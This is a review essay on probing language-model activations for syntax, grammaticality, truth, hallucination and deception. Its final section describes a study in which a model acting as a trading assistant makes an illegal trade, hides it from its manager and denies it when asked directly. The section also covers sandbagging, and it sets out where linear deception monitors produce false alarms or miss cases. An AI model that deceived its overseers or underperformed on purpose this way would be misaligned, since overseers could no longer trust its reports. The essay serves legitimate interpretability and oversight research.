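The standard set of pairs is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. It has 67 paradigms, each with 1,000 pairs generated from templates. They cover 13 English phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement and anaphor agreement, in which words like "themselves" must match the noun they refer to. One pair is "The cats licked themselves." and "The cats licked itself." A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than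 the ungrammatical one. This tests the model's behaviour without using its activations, but researchers can also run probes on the same sentences.

### Reading a parse tree from activations

A parse tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The dogs near the cat sleep", "dogs" depends on "sleep", "cat" depends on "dogs", and each remaining word depends on the next noun. The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. "Dogs" and "sleep" are one link apart, while "cat" and "sleep" are two links apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence.

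Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe in 2019 to find such trees in activations. The probe learns a matrix B so that, for any two words i and j,

|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of links between i and j

For a new sentence, the researcher computes this distance for every pair of words, then picks the links that connect all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score, UUAS (undirected unlabeled attachment score), is the share of true links that the probe finds.

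If the probe places "sleep" closer to "cat" than to "dogs", it will link the verb to the wrong noun and get the other four links right, for a UUAS of 4/5 = 0.8. The score is high even though the probe misses the link between "dogs" and "sleep", which determines whether the verb should be "sleep" or "sleeps".

### Do better trees go with better choices?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose activations yield better parse trees also do better on BLiMP. They trained structural probes and two variants on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. The training sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, and the Stanza parser produced their trees. To reduce the influence of word meanings, they subtracted each word's input embedding from its activation. They chose the layer using the treebank, then ran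 the probes unchanged on the grammatical sentence from every BLiMP pair.

The probes' scores were in a similar range on BLiMP and held-out newspaper text, so their ability to recover trees transferred from natural sentences to templated ones. But those scores were poor predictors of how often a model chose the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair. For the structural probe, the regression of BLiMP accuracy on UUAS had an adjusted R² of 0.049 and a p-value of 0.117. For a probe that predicts which word each word depends on, the slope was zero.

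Only one of the 13 phenomena, anaphor agreement, showed a significant relationship, and only for two of the three probes. Agarwal and colleagues give this result little weight because a control probe also produced a significant correlation, on irregular word forms. The control probe predicts how similar two words' meanings are, which has nothing to do with sentence structure. With this many comparisons, a few isolated correlations are to be expected.

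They also looked at individual sentences. For four of the hardest paradigms, two on subject-verb agreement and two on links between a question word and the gap it fills, they identified a critical edge, the link that seems most relevant to the choice. They then counted how often the probe found the edge and the model chose correctly, or both failed. In three of the four paradigms, the two outcomes matched in this way between 40% and 60% of the time for most models.

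This match rate may be no better than chance, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model each succeed. If the probe finds the edge in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50% of pairs, the two will match 50% of the time when they are unrelated. They will match only 60% of the time even with the strongest possible link, where the model chooses correctly only when the probe finds the edge. If both succeed 90% of the time, they will match 82% of the time even when unrelated. A measure that corrects for these success rates, such as Cohen's kappa, would be more informative.

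In the last comparison, Agarwal and colleagues tested, for each model and each of the 67 paradigms, whether the average UUAS was higher on pairs the model got right than on pairs it got wrong. The difference was significant for at least five models in only 8 paradigms. They describe the two distributions as largely overlapping in the others, which make up over 85% of the benchmark. However, a non-significant result doesn't establish overlap, because the test could easily miss a real difference when one group is small. A model that gets 98% of a paradigm right leaves only 20 wrong pairs to compare with 980 right ones.

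### A failure of probes, or two different measurements?

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that syntactic probing doesn't reliably reveal what a model knows about syntax, and that behavioural tests remain the gold standard. An explanation less damaging to probing is that recovering a parse tree and choosing between two sentences require different information.

"The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" have the same syntax tree. A model could represent that tree correctly and still choose the ungrammatical sentence, because the choice depends on "cats" being plural and the tree doesn't record number. A model could also choose correctly without using a tree, because one sequence of words is more common. The critical-edge test comes closer to measuring the relevant information, but an edge between subject and verb doesn't record number either.

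The two measurements also use different activations. A model that reads from left to right computes a verb's probability from the activations at the words before it. The probe finds the subject-verb link partly from the activation at the verb itself, which the model computes after making that prediction.

The comparison across models is also fairly weak statistically. The adjusted R² of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy. With 32 models, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected more than half the time. Many of the models belong to the same families, so they aren't fully independent observations.

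So the study is good evidence against using parse recovery as a substitute for testing behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the probes fail to find syntax. It also does not show whether models use the parse trees that the probes recover, because Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions like those in work on agreement circuits.

### Web text and hand-built sentences

A cleaner comparison of substrates keeps the measurement the same and changes only the sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) did this for parse recovery in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on activations from Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large, using a human-annotated treebank of English web text. Then they tested the probes on held-out web sentences and on 80,000 sentences generated from a small hand-written grammar.

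Besides the structural probe, they used a polar probe, which also predicts the type of link between two words. It trains B so that the vector B(h_i − h_j) points in roughly the same direction for every link of one type, such as subject to verb. The vector's length then indicates whether the two words are linked, and its direction indicates the type of link and which word depends on the other.

The constructed sentences separate properties that usually occur together in web text. Adverbs put more words between subject and verb without adding another noun ("The mouse quickly and silently moves"). Embedded clauses deepen the structure but keep the innermost subject next to its verb ("The cat that the fox chases moves").

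| Property | Effect on accuracy, web text | Effect on accuracy, built sentences |
|---|---|---|
| More words between the linked words | Lower | Lower, by about 40 points at a distance of three words |
| Deeper position in the tree | Lower | Lower |
| Less predictable words | Little or none | Small, and opposite for the two linked words |
| A noun just before the verb that matches the subject in number | Not tested | Lower than with a non-matching noun |
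| A verb that doesn't agree with its subject | Not tested | Lower |

Results on the two substrates agree in the first three rows, but the built sentences also reveal an important failure. When a single prepositional phrase separated subject and verb, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe got more parses wrong than right. It tended to link the verb to both nouns. People sometimes make similar mistakes, but rarely with sentences this simple.

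An average over web text can easily hide this, because most links in the treebank connect neighbouring words and the probe does well on those. For example, if 90% of links are short and the probe finds 90% of them, it scores 84% overall even if it finds only 30% of the long ones.

The models may parse the built sentences correctly despite the low scores. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several other possible explanations for the scores, including that the training data has few long links and that models represent syntax in a form a linear probe can't read. They propose refitting the probe on the built sentences in future work, which would help to separate these explanations.

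### Nonsense words

Jabberwocky probing, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, is an older way to separate syntax from vocabulary. Researchers replace a sentence's content words with invented ones and keep the grammar, which might produce "The florps near the dax blick". A probe that has learned syntax should still find the syntax tree, while one that relies on associations between words such as "dogs" and "sleep" should fail. Diego-Simón and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell as evidence that probe performance doesn't carry over to such sentences.

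They suggest that their probes might cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep ones, because word predictability had only a small effect. But a sentence can be nonsensical because it puts real words in surprising places or because it uses invented words. A real word's embedding still gives the model much of the information it needs, such as whether the word is a noun or a verb, while an invented word provides only its ending and context. The result for unpredictable words is therefore encouraging for sentences like "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", but it doesn't answer the Jabberwocky objection.

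### Probing for grammaticality itself

A probe can also predict directly whether a sentence is grammatical, which is much closer to what BLiMP tests. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made the training data by damaging natural text. They took 50,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank and from books in Project Gutenberg, and altered each one in one of three ways:

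- inserting one to five random words
- deleting one to five words
- shuffling five neighbouring words or punctuation marks

The original sentences are the positives and the damaged ones are the negatives. Damaging text at random doesn't always break its grammar, but Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of a sample of the damaged sentences ungrammatical. Insertions lengthen a sentence and deletions shorten it, so length is roughly balanced between the classes. Other artefacts remain, such as a random word inserted after the final full stop, which changes the token whose activation the probe reads. BLiMP sentences don't have this artefact, so a probe that relied on it would do badly on them.

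Wang and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for each of six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, choosing the layer using held-out damaged text. They tested the probes on BLiMP and on two datasets whose sentences they scored individually: CoLA, with 10,657 sentences and human-curated judgements, and SyntaxGym, a smaller collection of grammatical test cases. As a baseline, they scored each sentence by the average log-probability the model gave its tokens. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, with 95% intervals where they are wider than one point.

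| Score | BLiMP, paired accuracy | BLiMP, AUROC | CoLA, AUROC | SyntaxGym, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.67–0.71 |
| Sentence probability | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.49–0.54 |

The first two columns use the same sentences and the same scores. On anaphor agreement, probability picks the grammatical sentence in 99% of pairs but has an AUROC of 0.65, while the probe picks it in 98% of pairs and has an AUROC of 0.93. A grammatical sentence about something unusual can easily be less probable than an ungrammatical one about something ordinary, and comparing within pairs hides this.

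The simple model of paired scores given earlier lets us estimate how much subject matter affects each score. The spread between items is about three times the noise within a pair for sentence probability, but about equal to it for the probe. These figures are rough because BLiMP mixes easy and hard phenomena, but they suggest that the probe's main advantage is that it depends less on what a sentence is about.

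The choice of metric can change which method scores higher. On a set of Dutch minimal pairs, probes trained on English had a higher AUROC than sentence probability but a lower paired accuracy in all four models tested. For Gemma-2-9B, AUROC was 0.73 for the probe and 0.63 for sentence probability, while paired accuracy was 0.84 for the probe and 0.86 for sentence probability.

Wang and colleagues also trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on the damaged text. These probes had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, compared with about 0.72 to 0.79 in the other direction. A random word in the middle of a sentence is easier to detect than "itself" in place of "themselves", so the higher scores don't show that BLiMP is the better training set. They do show that a probe trained only on template sentences can separate newspaper and book sentences from damaged copies. The counting probes of Merzouk and colleagues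 did not transfer this well to ordinary questions.

In damaged text, though, a program made the bad sentences by altering ones that people wrote, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real errors rarely look like random insertions or shuffles. BLiMP and SyntaxGym consist of constructed examples, and CoLA's sentences come from linguistics publications. None of these datasets shows how well the probes would detect errors that people make in ordinary writing, such as essays by language learners.

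### Three ways to score a grammaticality probe

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested a wider range of models, 25 in all, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. They fitted difference-of-means probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested them on BLiMP in three ways:

- classifying each sentence by whether its probe score is above a fixed threshold
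- checking whether the grammatical member of each pair has the higher probe score
- checking whether the grammatical member has the higher probability, with no probe involved

Classifying by a fixed threshold generally gave the lowest accuracy, partly for mathematical reasons. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.79 can classify at most about 72% of a balanced test set correctly. Wang and colleagues' probe for Gemma-2-9B had that AUROC and got 88% of the pairs right. A paper could report any of these three figures as the probe's performance on BLiMP.

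Which of the two paired measures scored higher depended on model size. In small models, probability beat the probe by as much as 13.4 points, but the gap shrank as models grew and then reversed, with the probe ahead by up to 6.9 points. Across the 25 models, the probe's advantage had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. Wang and colleagues found the probe ahead on BLiMP pairs in all their models, which fits this trend because their smallest model had a billion parameters. But they also used a more flexible probe, more training data and the best layer, while Li and Kim always used the last layer, so size may not be the only reason.

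Averages also hide large differences between phenomena. The probe did better than probability in nearly every model on some paradigms, and worse in nearly every model on others. Li and Kim conclude that the two measures are complementary. Even a probe trained to detect grammaticality disagrees with the model's own choices on some paradigms, so it is unsurprising that Agarwal and colleagues found some disagreement between tree recovery and those choices.

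### Is it grammar or just oddness?

A probe that detects odd sentences of any kind would also do well on most of these tests. Li and Kim checked for several versions of this problem. In one check, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, reversing the usual relationship between grammaticality and probability. A probe that relied on probability should then fail on ordinary test sentences, but accuracy dropped by at most 3.2 points for any model.

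Probes detected no signal beyond noise at the word just before the two sentences in a pair diverge in grammaticality, where no grammatical difference exists yet. In most models of reasonable size, probes fitted to one BLiMP paradigm also worked on paradigms for other phenomena, although accuracy at the end of the sentence averaged 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena. Template overlap can't easily explain transfer from, say, agreement errors to misplaced question words.

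The influence of odd meanings is harder to rule out completely. Wang and colleagues found that their probe did worse than sentence probability at separating plausible sentences ("The actor won the award") from implausible ones ("The actor won the battle"), as a grammar probe should. In Li and Kim's experiments, grammar probes succeeded on about 11% of tests for properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% for other grammatical contrasts. They conclude that the direction mixes grammaticality with general acceptability, and that grammaticality is the larger part. They plan to try nonsense words next, which would be a good way to reduce the remaining influence of meaning substantially.

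### When "naturalistic" means written by a model

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) later extended polar probes from grammar to meaning. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, they trained the probes on short synthetic descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps and similar structures. A layout description might begin "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The probe has to recover which objects are adjacent and in what direction. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, its predicted distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true ones.

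The design controls for word distance, which was also a problem for the syntax probes. Related objects tend to appear close together in a description, so a probe could use word distance instead of the described relation. The researchers therefore end each description with a list of all the objects in a fixed order and read the activations there. Ordinary text doesn't end with such a list, so a probe for natural descriptions would need another way to control for word distance.

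Probes trained on the controlled layouts did substantially better than chance and better than an untrained baseline on both a "naturalistic" set and a version in English, French, Italian and Spanish. But a language model wrote the naturalistic set, which covers the same kind of spatial layout as the training data, with more variety in how the relations are phrased. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, new phrasings lowered the scores only modestly, while object names the probe hadn't seen in training lowered them much more.

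The naturalistic set is therefore still synthetic, but more varied. The result is evidence that the probe doesn't depend on one wording or one language, as a probe trained on fixed phrases easily could. The probe has not yet been tested on directions that a person gives to a friend, with landmarks left out and corrections halfway through.

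## Does a truth direction survive rewording and new tasks?

Truth is a harder test for probes than grammar, because the model must encode a fact as well as parse a sentence. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark claimed that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along one direction. But Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes Azaria and Mitchell had trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated versions of those statements.

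### Why negation can reverse a probe

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced this failure to the choice of layer. They trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out plain statements. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers transferred well to negated statements.

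The earlier calculation for a fixed context explains the reversal. Let T be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let P be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The product TP is +1 whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the statement is negated. A model could compute TP from the two names alone. Suppose it represents both T and TP, with TP κ times as strong as T.

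A probe trained only on plain statements picks up both, so its score on a negated statement is T(1 − κ²), which has the wrong sign if κ is above 1.

Poulis and colleagues measured how much truth-related variance each of two such directions explains. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1, which puts κ² near 3.8. At layer 12 they explained about 0.33 each, so κ² is near 1 and the score near zero. In later layers the general direction dominates. These values of κ are rough, but they fit the observed reversal followed by recovery.

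Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to weaker models instead. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC on its negated statements exceeded 0.5, which is a low bar. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Llama-3.1-8B probes used layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a deeper layer might well have done better. Model size probably matters too. Marks and Tegmark also found better transfer in larger LLaMA-2 models in later experiments, described in a comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise?*

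### Refitting on altered statements

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether new wording makes a statement's truth harder for a probe to detect. They altered the statements, trained new probes on the altered text and tested them on held-out examples altered in the same way, so low scores don't just reflect a failure to transfer from the original wording.

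The study covers ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset, True-False, consists of simple statements. The other three (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) pair a question with a candidate answer. Haller and colleagues compared a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which asks the model whether a statement is correct and uses the probability it gives to that answer. They altered the text in five ways:

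- one to five typing errors
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5
- negation, which reverses the label
- unusual clause order, as in "In France, the city of Paris is"
- machine translation into French or Spanish

They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the altered text is to a model. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. For OLMo, whose training data is public, average perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often six-token sequences from the statements occur in that data.

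For each model, dataset and method, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The slopes for that model and dataset were −0.46 for the linear probe, −0.43 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The table gives neural-network slopes for four of the instruction-tuned models.

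| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

Most slopes are negative, which is good evidence that truth becomes harder to read as text gets stranger. Their sizes are harder to interpret. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but the usual standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, so it can't be below −1. Whatever the scale, we can't tell from the slopes how many points of AUROC a model lost.

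The slopes are also weak evidence that the 70-billion-parameter model is the most brittle. If two models both lose 0.2 of AUROC, but perplexity rises by 40 for the first and by 20 for the second, the second model's slope is twice as steep.

A flat slope can mean that a probe was already close to chance on the original statements. Haller and colleagues left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, as its AUROC on those statements was only 0.59. The linear probe on Gemma-3-4B had a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00 on all four datasets, which looks more like a probe that never worked than a perfectly robust one.

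### Is the knowledge brittle?

Haller and colleagues conclude that models hold shallow knowledge that depends on familiar phrasing. But the alterations may also make statements hard to interpret. A model that can't recognise the misspelling "Tixna" may still have learned where Tirana is. In one check, the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly in their original form. The neural network's slope was −0.67 on these questions and −0.53 on the full set, so ignorance of the original facts doesn't explain the decline. But the check doesn't establish that the model could interpret the altered questions. A better check would ask the model to restore each statement's original wording, then score only the statements it restored correctly.

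Some alterations also change the label. "Thallium has the symbol Tl" is true, but one wrong letter in the symbol makes it false. Typing errors turn true statements false much more often than the reverse. If a tenth of the statements labelled true had become false, the label-noise formula given earlier would reduce an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.93 without any change in how well the model represents truth.

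Results may also depend on where the probe reads the activations. Haller and colleagues always used the last token, and they chose the layer on the original text. Stray punctuation or a new clause order can change the last token, and the information may be easier to read elsewhere. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), moving the reading position from the statement's last token to the token that ends the turn raised a truth probe's scores from about 0.6 to 0.9, though that paper tested models playing characters who assert falsehoods, not typing errors.

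Negation had no effect on the refitted probes, which Haller and colleagues take as evidence that the representations are robust to it, but refitting makes this test too easy. If every statement in the altered set contains a negation, TP always equals −T, so a new probe can succeed by learning that a matching city and country mean "false", even if the representations don't reflect the "not" at all. P(True), which depends on the model's own answer, got worse on negated statements.

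Translation is the best evidence for their conclusion. French and Spanish sentences are ordinary language, yet AUROC fell more with translation than with other alterations. Perplexity hardly rose, so unfamiliar text can't fully explain the drop. Translation errors may have contributed, and the model may know fewer facts in French.

Paraphrases would be a more natural test, as Haller and colleagues acknowledge, but they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Two smaller studies tried paraphrasing and got opposite results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained correctness probes on original answers and tested them on answers to unseen questions with openings like "To be precise" added. The AUROC was still 0.926, but this is an easy test because the answer itself stays the same.

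*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction on reworded questions, and the AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing a few words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If rewording gradually weakened a truth signal, the lighter edits should have had a smaller effect. So the direction may depend on something specific to the original questions, perhaps a result of the fine-tuning. Either way, these results are weak evidence about truth directions in ordinary models.

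### From statements to questions

Bao and colleagues also tested probes trained on plain and negated statements about the six topics on two question-answering datasets, MMLU and TriviaQA. The probes did better than chance on both. Adding example questions with answers to the prompt generally improved the probes' accuracy, and on MMLU their accuracy changed little when three of the five examples had wrong answers. So the probes appear to respond to whether the final answer is correct, with the earlier answers serving as context.

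The evidence that truth directions transfer better in more capable models comes from negation and other logical forms. For question answering, Bao and colleagues tested only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

On MMLU, the transferred probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. The MMLU-trained probes therefore probably fell short of the best achievable AUROC, perhaps because they had only about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 dimensions. If the random split also put the correct and incorrect answers to the same question on different sides, that would have lowered their scores further.

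Bao and colleagues then used a probe to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Of the sampled answers, 55.3% were right. The filter kept 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. It therefore removed only 7% of the right answers, but also only 35% of the wrong ones. The probe transferred usefully from sentences about cities and chemical symbols, but it was far from a reliable filter.

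The results on news summaries are less convincing because the true summaries came from one dataset and the false ones from another, so the probes could have relied on differences between the sources.

These findings are compatible with the rewording study. MMLU questions are new to a probe trained on short statements, but they are fluent text that the model can process, while many of Haller and colleagues' alterations damage the text. Bao and colleagues also test whether an existing direction still beats chance, whereas Haller and colleagues measure how well a new probe can separate true statements from false ones. A direction can transfer to new questions and still become hard to detect when those questions contain five typing errors. The type of probe explains little of the difference in results, since linear and non-linear probes performed similarly within each study.

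*How well do truth probes generalise?* covers more tasks, with about 1,500 linear probes trained on Llama-2-13B-Chat using 18 datasets and each tested on all 18. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. This measure overstates transfer because it doesn't subtract chance accuracy. If the best probe is 90% accurate on a yes/no task, random guessing recovers 56% of that accuracy, and a probe that recovers 80% achieves only 55% of the best probe's gain over chance.

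### When the task needs several steps

Poulis and colleagues found a clearer limit by making the statements harder without changing the subject. One task was to judge sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on sentences with only two cities reached 0.57 on the five-city task, which is 22% of the first probe's gain over chance. With two cities, the model can check each fact separately without keeping a count.

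Probes trained on arithmetic equations with one operation also got much worse on equations with two or three. For three operations, even a refitted probe reached only 0.59 under one of the prompts. That score may be low because the model can't do the sums, since the labels indicate whether an equation is correct, not whether the model knows it. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers. Harder statements were also longer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate difficulty from length.

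Adding an instruction to the prompt also changed the results. When the prompt began by asking whether the statement was correct, probes trained without that question became much less accurate on simple facts at some layers. But transfer between tasks sometimes improved when the prompts for both tasks included the question. For example, probes trained on one-operation equations averaged 0.96 on factual statements without the question and 1.0 with it.

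### One direction or a sum of several?

Two tasks may share a truth direction even if probes transfer poorly between them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have some directions that work for many kinds of truth and others that work for only one, and that a probe may learn a mixture. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. These probes largely failed on some kinds of lying, which is different from falsehood, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

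Ying and colleagues take the joint probe as evidence of a general direction, and it does show that a single direction can separate the classes in every dataset. But a sum of unrelated directions could do the same. Suppose five datasets each have their own truth direction, at right angles to the others, with the classes six standard deviations apart along it. The classes in each dataset are then 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 standard deviations apart along the sum of the five directions, which still gives an AUROC of 0.97. Success on a dataset left out of the joint training would be better evidence.

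For the five kinds of statement, transfer from one kind to another already provides such evidence. The evidence is weaker for the lying datasets, where the argument relies on joint training. The steering results also give little reason to think the model uses the general direction. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth increased the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly worsened its performance.

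### Hallucinations in short answers and long text

A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. Detecting one is similar to detecting a false statement, except that the model writes the text. Using controlled pairs, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found that removing the difference-of-means direction reduced detection to chance in three models. They limit this claim to paired examples.

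Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. The long answers contain many names, dates and citations, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each as supported or not. The short answers come from TriviaQA and each contain one name or other item to check. On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers, even with more training examples.

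One possible reason is that short-answer probes mainly learn whether the model is uncertain about its next word. The table compares the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simple measure of uncertainty, with a linear probe trained on both kinds of text.

| Method, Llama-3.1-8B | Short answers | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 |

Uncertainty is enough to detect errors in short answers but not in long text, where a model may hesitate between several correct ways to continue. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also found that measures of output confidence beat activation probes on TriviaQA in every model above 410 million parameters. Obeso and colleagues didn't test whether this difference between short and long text explains the asymmetry, but it would account for why adding more short answers doesn't close the gap.

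Errors in the labels for long text are another possible cause. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the annotation process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. If the real labels had the same error rates and the errors were random, even a perfect detector could score at most about 0.82. The probe scored 0.85, so either the annotation is more accurate on real answers or the probe has learned some of the annotator's mistakes. Learning those mistakes would explain part of the advantage of training on long text.

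Factors other than length also limit transfer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, which labels hallucinations in text based on supplied documents, and tested them on HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had already found poor transfer between tasks of this kind. It suggested that the probes might be overfitting to each dataset's confounds, and that training on many tasks might reveal a shared signal if one exists. Obeso and colleagues got their best overall results by training on a mixture of short and long answers. This fits the suggestion but doesn't settle whether the signal is shared, because a joint probe can also add up separate signals.

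## Do probes trained on instructed lies detect other lies?

A false statement from a language model may be a mistake or a lie, and Ying and colleagues' truth probes largely failed on some kinds of lying. Researchers have therefore built probes for deception itself. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal, such as hiding that it broke a rule. Current models seldom do this on their own, so most studies train probes on lies that the prompt asks for, called instructed deception. A useful probe would also have to detect spontaneous deception, in which a model lies without being asked.

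### From a true sentence to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained the Apollo Research probe that scored 0.964 on Roleplaying. Its training pairs are much like Bajwa and Poesio's. Each pair uses the same true fact, cut off before the end, as the reply to two requests, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a dishonest person. The training data therefore contains no lies, and the model didn't write the replies.

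The probe is a logistic regression on layer 22 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and its score for a reply is the average over the reply's tokens. Llama wrote the test replies itself, in four settings, and GPT-4o labelled most of the replies honest, deceptive or ambiguous.

| Test | Does the prompt ask for deception? | Honest replies | Deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | It casts the model as someone with a reason to lie | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
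| Insider trading, report | No | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up question | No | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Yes, with step-by-step instructions | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

In the insider-trading tests, Llama plays a trading assistant under pressure to make money and receives an illegal tip about a merger. It makes the trade in about a quarter of runs, then has to report to its manager. Nobody tells it to hide the tip. If its report hides or is vague about what it knew, the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger, and Llama denies it in 96% of these cases.

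The 0.999 on the reports is the best evidence here that a probe can transfer from instructed to uninstructed lies, but it probably overstates the probe's ability. The researchers excluded 324 of the 1,329 reports as ambiguous, and they acknowledge that this may have removed the hard cases. The lies are also blatant. Llama often writes in its reasoning that it must avoid suspicion, and GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading the transcripts. The researchers didn't score the reasoning tokens, but activations in the reply depend on earlier tokens, so the probe may be detecting a plan that the model has already written down.

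### The lie or the situation?

AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones in the same setting. To see how the probe might work as a monitor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a threshold that flags 1% of Llama's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. At that threshold the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies, but it also flagged many honest replies in the test settings. The researchers think the probe responds both to whether the situation is related to deception and to whether the reply is deceptive.

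An invented example shows how this can produce such a high catch rate. Suppose a tempting situation adds 3 to the score, a lie adds another 2, and scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary chat averages 0, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of it. That threshold catches 99.6% of the lies, but it also flags 75% of the honest replies in tempting situations. A company whose model constantly handles confidential financial information would get many false alarms.

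Results from a second probe support this explanation. The researchers trained it on honest and deceptive replies from Roleplaying, where every situation tempts the model to deceive, so temptation couldn't distinguish the two kinds of reply. This probe was slightly better than the original on insider-trading reports but much worse at separating deceptive replies from ordinary chat. It also did significantly worse on sandbagging, perhaps because the original probe's training pairs and the sandbagging prompts both contain instructions to deceive.

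The catch rate also depends heavily on the choice of layer. Two layers later, it fell to nearly zero on both insider-trading tests. The probe still separated honest from deceptive replies reasonably well within each test, but their scores had shifted relative to those of ordinary chat.

Individual errors in Roleplaying fall into a few types:

- An employee admits to having exaggerated their part in a project. The reply is honest, but the probe gives it a very high deception score. The researchers suspect that the probe tracks something close to morality as well as honesty.
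- A student apologises for a late essay and then invents a family emergency. The probe scores the lie as deceptive and the apology as honest, and the average falls just below the threshold.
- A game-show contestant truthfully denies having seen an episode, and the probe scores the answer as deceptive for no clear reason.

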